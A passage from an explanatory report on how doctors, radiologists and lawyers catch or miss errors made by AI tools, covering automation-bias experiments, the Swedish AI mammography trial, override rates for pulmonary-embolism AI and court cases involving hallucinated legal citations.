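The study also can't show how much the training helped, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors. Twenty hours of training didn't make participants immune to AI errors, though they might have done worse without it. A general warning that models make mistakes may make doctors stricter, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

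The AI's explanations may not reveal this either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again. After a misleading answer, their second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning before a third attempt did not remove the effect. The doctors did tend to rate the misleading answers less favourably, so they may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing the right diagnosis. The estimates are very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the main odds ratio of 6 to nearly 5,900.

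### Warnings attached to each answer

A warning about a particular case could help a doctor know where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June. The doctors again had six invented cases and optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups saw serious planted errors in three of the cases.

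One group saw only the advice. The second group first saw how accurately ChatGPT performs on standard medical tests. They then saw an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy beside it, shown as a number and a traffic light. The estimate came from the average rating of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

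This is the only one of the three remedies supported by a randomised comparison. The interval is wide, so the real gain could be negligible or nearly double the estimate. The trial also tested both parts of the warning together. The traffic light probably contributed more to the gain, because it gave information about the specific case, whereas the general accuracy figure was the same for right and wrong answers. Because the score averages sound and flawed cases, it can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. A yellow or red light on correct advice could make a doctor drop a good diagnosis, and a hospital would need to know how often that happens.

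Planted errors are also easier for the rating models to catch. Qazi and colleagues put the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, all three might make it too. The light would then be green for the wrong answer, and a doctor who had come to rely on it might check less than one who had no light. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes.

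### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's

The third remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, requires doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Doctors who have already examined the evidence are expected to treat the AI's suggestion as a second opinion and notice when it differs from their own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave this remedy a difficult test in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November.

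In one study, 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with help from what they were told was an AI system. More than a third were final-year medical students, and the rest ranged from residents to chief doctors. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

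The researchers had told everyone that the system was 96% accurate, but they controlled its verdicts and made it fail in stages. It was right in 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was wrong in all of the last ten. During those last ten, the screen also showed the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

Participants got 81% of the recordings right in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of AI errors they caught, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's verdict caught 52% of the errors, and those who saw the verdict first caught 65%.

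This result is more troubling because the first group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer showed no significant decline over the four blocks. It was also higher than the accuracy of the final answers people gave once the system had begun to fail. Cognitive forcing got people to form their own judgement, as intended, but some of them must have classified a recording correctly, seen the AI disagree and switched to the wrong answer.

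Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. The advertised 96% accuracy may have contributed, since a person who disagrees with a system that is supposedly right that often has reason to think the mistake is their own. A warning that starts with a general accuracy figure, as the one in the second Qazi trial did, will therefore falsely reassure doctors if the system gets worse after a hospital installs it.

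Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted after the experiment, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

Participants also did worse than the AI while it still worked well. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, and participants were right 81% of the time. They must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

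The experiment doesn't show that cognitive forcing is harmful in general. Each group had only 24 people, the gap between them appeared under a total breakdown that few hospitals will see, and participants could not examine the patient or read the notes. The researchers cite earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI, but here it gave no protection during the breakdown. One possible improvement is to have someone other than the contradicted doctor make the final decision. The software could record the doctor's first answer and, if the AI disagrees, send the case to a colleague who sees neither answer. Each disagreement would take a second doctor's time, which might be manageable at an error rate of one in ten.

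### How far the experiments resemble practice

Errors were far more frequent in these experiments than most doctors would expect at work. They appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts, in half of the cases shown to doctors who received flawed advice in the Qazi trials, and in half of the heart-sound verdicts. Researchers plant this many errors because, at a realistic rate, they would need thousands of cases to record enough misses to analyze.

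However, small errors may be almost that common in practice. The 58 drafts in the children's emergency department trial contained 44 unsupported additions and wrong expansions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers summaries that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for 100 emergency visits. Only a third were free of errors, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Few of these errors were dangerous. Across the summaries by GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, only three scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or more on a harm scale that went up to 7.

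Serious errors are rare and mixed in with many trivial ones. A doctor might correct several clumsy phrases a day but see the AI miss a case of ketoacidosis only once in a career. None of the experiments reproduced these conditions. Doctors could well catch a smaller share of errors under them, since people search less carefully for things they almost never find. Sánchez adds that fluent, confident AI text could lead doctors to trust it more than they trusted older decision aids, but found no study that tested this directly.

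Other differences favour real practice. Doctors there often know the patient, can open the full record and may telephone if something seems odd, and their mistakes have real consequences. They can also choose when to rely on the tool. In a hospital pilot covering 384 discharges, physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Missing details remained the main concern. But doctors at work are more tired and rushed than volunteers in a quiet room.

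Hospitals could measure how often their doctors catch AI errors without deliberately adding errors to drafts. Most can already see how often doctors edit a draft, but in Biro's test some doctors edited the text and left the error in. Yesil argues that auditors should compare the unedited AI draft with the final record to find the errors that remained. For a sample of messages, a second doctor could read the patient's original question and record, decide what a safe reply must contain, and only then read the reply the hospital sent. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to monitor systems across many patients. A doctor who sees a few dozen outputs a week, and often never learns which were right, has little chance of noticing that a tool's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%.

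## Radiologists reading scans alongside AI

Computer aids for reading breast X-rays date from the 1980s (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*), so radiologists have had longer than most doctors to get used to computer advice. Their readings are also easier to check than replies to patients, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether someone had cancer. Even so, two prominent results seem to contradict each other. In an experiment, radiologists did far worse when an AI gave them wrong advice. In a trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it.

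### How radiologists read a mammogram

A mammogram is a set of X-rays of the breasts, usually two of each breast from different angles. Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms. A radiologist looks for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists in these programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study.

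Many screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan independently. If they disagree, a consensus meeting or another radiologist decides. European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening with two readers found only about 70% of cancers. Most of the rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

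### Where AI can come in

AI can sort scans by risk before anyone reads them, so that only the riskiest get two readers. It can also mark suspicious areas on the image, often with a score, or replace one of the two readers.

Radiologists check different things depending on how the AI is used. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks on a scan is reviewing its output and may be swayed by it. If the AI replaces one of two readers and the radiologist doesn't see its result, a person has to weigh that result only when the two disagree. AI that sorts scans by risk gets the least human review, because scans it scores as low-risk go to one reader instead of two, and nobody approves that decision case by case.

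### When the AI's advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an early experiment from 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* groups categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as a grey zone, and 4 and 5 as pointing to cancer. Beside each mammogram, the researchers showed a category that supposedly came from an AI but that they controlled. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

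| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows roughly how often radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, though a radiologist could also reject the suggestion and choose another wrong category. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell how differently its junior and senior staff handle a wrong one.

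Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high, which in practice would lead to needless tests. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found a similar pattern. When the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%, while among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers.

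Like the first Qazi trial, this experiment had no group working without AI, so the drop from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Some errors would also have made little difference to a patient, since categories 4 and 5 both indicate suspected cancer.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had picked cases to include many of the tool's mistakes, among them 14 cancers it had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

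Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on those scans, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Readers may have searched a little less because there was no mark, but the difference seems too small to explain the whole drop.

The readers did not always follow the AI's suggestions. On 14 cancer-free scans where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these scans, on which the AI placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Having the AI may also have made readers more reluctant to recall patients, which would explain both the missed cancers and the extra scans they cleared. All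 ten read the scans without AI first, so the order could also have had an effect.

Readers resist bad advice more often in some studies. In one from Milan, they followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that AI improves screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet). The trial assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast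 screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support therefore raised the share of cancers found without causing more false alarms, and it cut the reading workload by 44%.

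Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had set a 20% increase as the most they would accept, so the result shows that AI support was no worse by that standard, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

The share of cancers found is the number found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. It rose mainly because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early could help, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

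Detection rates in routine screening were also higher with AI. The same review reports that they rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and that a German study of 463,094 women found rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

### How both results can be true

The experiments measure what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while the trial measures how well the whole workflow performs when the AI is usually right. An AI can make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses and still improve the overall result. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI flags 850 of them.

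| | Women with cancer | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the cancer | 850 | 680 (80%) | 782 (92%) |
| AI misses the cancer | 150 | 60 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 812 (81%) |

Radiologists here catch only 20% of the cancers the AI misses, half as many as they would find alone. With the AI, they miss cancer at screening in 30 women they would otherwise have diagnosed, but they find 102 cancers they would otherwise have missed. If the AI missed half of all cancers and radiologists responded to it in the same way, the number of cancers they found would fall from 600 to 560. At these rates, AI support helps radiologists find more cancers only if the AI flags more than about 63% of all cancers.

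This is why results from a test set with many AI errors can't predict what a screening programme will achieve. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers shown to Taib's readers, and Dratsch's radiologists got wrong advice on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. As in the tests of doctors, these proportions are higher than the rate at which AI misleads people at work.

AI support could both improve and worsen radiologists' readings by directing their attention. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they spent longer on areas that contained real lesions and were more accurate overall. But marks that draw the eye to one area can leave less attention for the rest of the image.

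The Swedish trial's main results don't give its catch rate, because they don't separate interval cancers the AI missed from those it flagged but a radiologist dismissed. They also don't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much from having two people read the riskier scans. A radiologist needs these details to judge how far to trust an unmarked scan, though a programme deciding whether to adopt the whole workflow may not.

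In the invented example, the gains and losses also fall on different women. A woman whose cancer the AI misses would have had a better chance without the AI, and she has no way of knowing this.

### Replacing one of the readers

A radiologist who finishes the first reading without seeing the AI's answer cannot be swayed by it during that reading. This goes further than cognitive forcing. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers the ScreenTrustCAD study, which compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more), enough to show that this combination was no worse.

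Someone still has to settle disagreements between the AI and the human reader, and that person may distrust a correct alarm from the AI or defer to a false one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this stage using the records of 50,000 women from two English screening centres. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, one human reader with AI was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women. However, the women already had their results, so the readers' decisions did not affect them. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial with 700,000 women at 30 UK sites is now testing the replacement of second readers in live screening.

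Good results with AI also depend on the threshold at which it flags a scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms and then on new scans at 12 British sites, where its output did not affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. A radiologist who never sees the AI's results cannot notice such a shift, so the screening programme has to monitor its overall figures to detect it.

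### Counting overrides in routine use

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because they waited for interval cancers to appear. Hospitals that use AI routinely often lack this follow-up, but they can easily count how often radiologists and the AI disagree.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine in ten of those cases. The essay takes this as evidence that experienced human judgement is valuable.

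The figures match those from a study at Northwell Health, a US health system, which Iversen (2026) describes in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. The study covered 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Aidoc's AI agreed with the radiologist's reading in 97.8% of cases. Chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

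| | Scans | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist reported none | about 175 | 85.6% |
| AI flagged nothing, radiologist reported a clot | about 540 | 89.8% |
| AI and radiologist agreed | about 31,800 | not part of the review |

Radiologists found about 485 clots that the AI had missed, or 15% of all confirmed clots. A hospital that relied on the AI alone would have left those clots undiagnosed.

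Not every disagreement was an override. The study compared the AI's output with the radiologist's reading, and a radiologist who spotted a clot before looking at the AI's result didn't overrule anything. The nine-in-ten figure also doesn't show that radiologists are generally more accurate than the AI. When a radiologist accepts a correct alarm about a clot they would have missed, the case counts as agreement, so the figure leaves out many of the cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist alone would have been wrong.

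An older study, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, had the opposite result. Researchers ran an AI on 3,316 scans that radiologists had already reported without it. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 95 scans, and the AI was right in about 70 of those cases. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI had missed 23. The two studies used different scans and possibly different software, but they show that who is usually right in a disagreement can depend a lot on whether the radiologist saw the AI's answer first.

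### The errors nobody overrides

Override accuracy is the share of rejections that are justified. It doesn't measure the catch rate, which also depends on how many errors radiologists missed. At Northwell, any missed errors would be among the 31,800 scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

If there were no clots that both the radiologists and the AI had missed, the radiologists would have caught all 485 of the clots the AI missed. If both had missed clots on another 500 scans, fewer than 2% of those they agreed were clear, the radiologists' catch rate would fall to 49%, but their override accuracy would stay at 88.7%. A radiologist who overrules the AI only in the most obvious cases can therefore have high override accuracy and still miss nearly all of its other errors.

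Another figure from the study seems to have the same gap. Iversen quotes a Northwell radiologist saying that "AI-informed radiologists" detected 99.2% of clots. Out of roughly 3,100 confirmed clots, radiologists wrongly dismissed about 25 that the AI had flagged. Those 25 misses alone lower the detection rate to 99.2%, so the figure appears to leave out any clot that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

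Not every AI tool agrees closely with radiologists. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, 52% of one tool's outputs on small growths in the lung conflicted completely with the radiologists' reports, and another 32% conflicted in part.

Radiologists' agreement with AI can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at another US health system through 117,063 scans for lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year of use, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. The drop in rejections is consistent with both explanations, which call for opposite responses from a hospital.

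The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an AI alert to examine it. The group that did this least, for about 8% of alerts, and the group that did it most, for about 45%, both agreed with 81% of the clots the AI flagged. A middle group, at 26%, agreed with 91%. Agreement varied even more between individuals, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been using the right threshold for accepting a flag.

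Follow-up scans provide limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, radiologist and AI agreed that 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or blood thinners may have cleared the clot in the meantime.

To estimate how many errors its radiologists and AI both made, a hospital could ask another radiologist to re-read a random sample of the scans on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. If 500 clots were hidden among the scans that Northwell's radiologists and AI both called clear, re-reading 1,000 of those scans would uncover about 17, assuming the second radiologist missed none. This is a modest amount of work, but the sample must include scans that nobody has reason to doubt.

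*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, scored every scan against a reference diagnosis, which makes it possible to estimate how often radiologists corrected the AI. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made seven. Even if all seven remaining errors came from the AI, the radiologists corrected at least 36 of its 43 errors, or about 84%. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, which radiologists can see on the screen and recheck. The AI missed only seven clots, too few to show how reliably radiologists find clots it does not mark.

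## Lawyers and judges checking citations written by AI

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a language model can invent these decisions as easily as it invents references in medical answers. Checking the citations takes much less expertise than checking a diagnosis, because courts publish decisions under numbers that anyone with access to a legal database can look up. Yet lawyers keep citing invented cases in court filings, and at least one judge has ruled in favour of someone who relied on them.

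### The check, step by step

A US citation such as "995 F.2d 348" means volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, page 348. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which an AI attached that number to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone checking a citation therefore has to compare the case name as well as the number.

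| Question | How to check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Look up the number and compare the name | Anyone with a complete database |
| Is the quotation in it? | Search the decision for the exact words and check the page | Anyone who can open the decision |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the decision | Usually someone with legal training |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated the case | Anyone with a subscription, plus a lawyer if the result is unclear |

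*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the first step can be done for free on CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, which has a lookup page that takes the reader straight to the cited case. Most citators require a paid subscription, though the Free Law Project is building a free one.

The third step is the hardest. A judge's opinion may set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a sentence can appear in a decision without being the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a decision may support a claim in one jurisdiction, or at one stage of a case, but not in another. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence.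 The tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claims. A citator search won't catch such an error, and a quick skim may not either, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns.

A filing can pass all four steps and still harm the client. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these mistakes.

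### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case began with a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. When Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because, they said, their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

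When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them. They asked ChatGPT for the text of the decisions it had invented, then submitted that text to the court as copies of the decisions, which contained more false citations. In effect, they checked ChatGPT's output against more of its own output. Searching for the six cases in any large legal database would have shown that they did not exist.

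In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they made misleading statements after others had raised the problem.

Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, then copied in its full text and added links to its citations. People use these databases to catch invented cases, so the databases themselves need some protection from them. The companies removed the text within days, and both now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented cases.

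### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It held 116 cases in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

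The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 entries on 12 October. Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Checking only that a cited authority exists would miss many of the errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of 2,203 cases (42%) involved a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support.

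Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the AI use more than in passing and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore counts errors that someone caught. Researchers would also need to know how many false citations went unnoticed to calculate a catch rate, and how many filings were AI-assisted to calculate an error rate.

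Researchers have begun to estimate how common AI-assisted filings are. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) it examined from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the errors left little doubt that someone had used AI. Calibration matters because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports a lower figure, one in five, from a study of federal courts.

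Neither estimate gives the number of false citations. Complaints mostly set out facts, and people may check what the AI wrote before filing it. Liu and colleagues tested unchecked output by giving eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and looking up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. The share that were fake or mismatched was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

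If 6.6% of citations were false and the errors were spread evenly, a document with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one false case. If AI drafting is as common as the Stanford study suggests, a few hundred US cases a year looks small. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Perhaps most people check their citations or use better tools, or perhaps courts miss most of the errors. The database can't show which explanation is right.

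### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

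Lawyers working alone have no colleague to read a draft, often have little time, and may not be able to afford the best databases, but these figures don't show that they are more careless. Most US law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of the list even if every firm made mistakes equally often. To compare the risk, Pfefferkorn would have needed to know how many AI-assisted documents each kind of firm filed. Large firms may also correct more errors before anyone outside sees them.

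### Legal research tools with their own databases

Specialist legal tools search a database of real law before they write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce invented cases, and some companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination‐Free?*, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it.

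| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |

The remaining answers were incomplete. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. All the tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which the researchers tested for comparison.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests date from 2024. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported the same error rates that June, after Westlaw's owner had given the researchers access. The companies have since changed their products, so current error rates may differ from the 17% and 33% reported. Those figures also refer to errors in answers to research questions, which a lawyer may correct before filing anything.

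Errors still occur with newer tools. According to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One case does not show how often such errors occur. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a research survey, found that new evaluations appear slowly while the tools change fast, and that each study measures a different task. A lawyer choosing a tool today therefore has little independent evidence of its error rate.

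### Four people who could catch the error

Whoever writes a filing can check it first and at the lowest cost. A supervising lawyer may read the draft next. After filing, the opposing side's lawyers look for weaknesses, and the judge and clerks read it last. Doctors reviewing AI drafts have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find mistakes.

Written rules and training can fail to keep AI errors out of court filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI committee. The firm had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff, but he still filed invented quotations from real cases. When he corrected the filing, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of what the cases had decided. The court fined him $2,500.

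NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had cited them blamed formatting errors, then cited more fake cases. The appeal papers ended up with 23 false citations. The opponent's check worked in this appeal, but opponents who represent themselves often have no subscription to a legal database.

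In Georgia, a trial judge sided with someone who had apparently relied on invented cases. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2025, according to Belanger (2025) in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. If a judge assumes that the opposing lawyers have looked up the cases, and those lawyers assume that whoever wrote the filing did, no one may have checked them.

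Checking also takes more work the later it happens. The author can delete a false citation before filing. Once it is filed, the opponent must search for the case and explain its absence to the court, which may then have to hold a hearing. Liu and colleagues note that judges have called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

### Fines, suspensions and certification rules

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, the database marks 116 as leading to a professional sanction. It lists a payment of more than a dollar in 158, with a median of $3,000. These payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The largest, about $110,000, came in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court held that deleting fake cases was not a correction if the lawyer kept the claims those cases were cited to support.

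In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. Other courts respond more mildly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that responded to nonexistent quotations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

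Some courts have adopted rules to prevent citation errors. According to UNC Law Library, in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Demir reports similar proposals from California's state bar and in Texas. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule on AI but decided against it.

A rule about citations is better than a rule about AI use, because people may not think of a search engine as AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated in an internet search. Someone in that position could honestly certify that they hadn't used a chatbot.

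Lawyers already had a duty to verify what they tell a court, so certification mainly reminds them of it and makes failures harder to excuse. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign the certification and file false citations anyway. A court could instead require a link to or copy of every cited decision, which would force the filer to find each one, though Mata shows that the copy would have to come from a recognised database.

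### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do the first step for a whole document at once. Free Law Project offers developers a tool that compares every citation in a text with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. But a flagged citation may still be real, since no free US database is complete.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do more of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of case decisions, most of them wrong. The errors ranged from invented cases to real cases that didn't support the claim.

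| Checker | Errors caught | Share of flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 63% | 76% |

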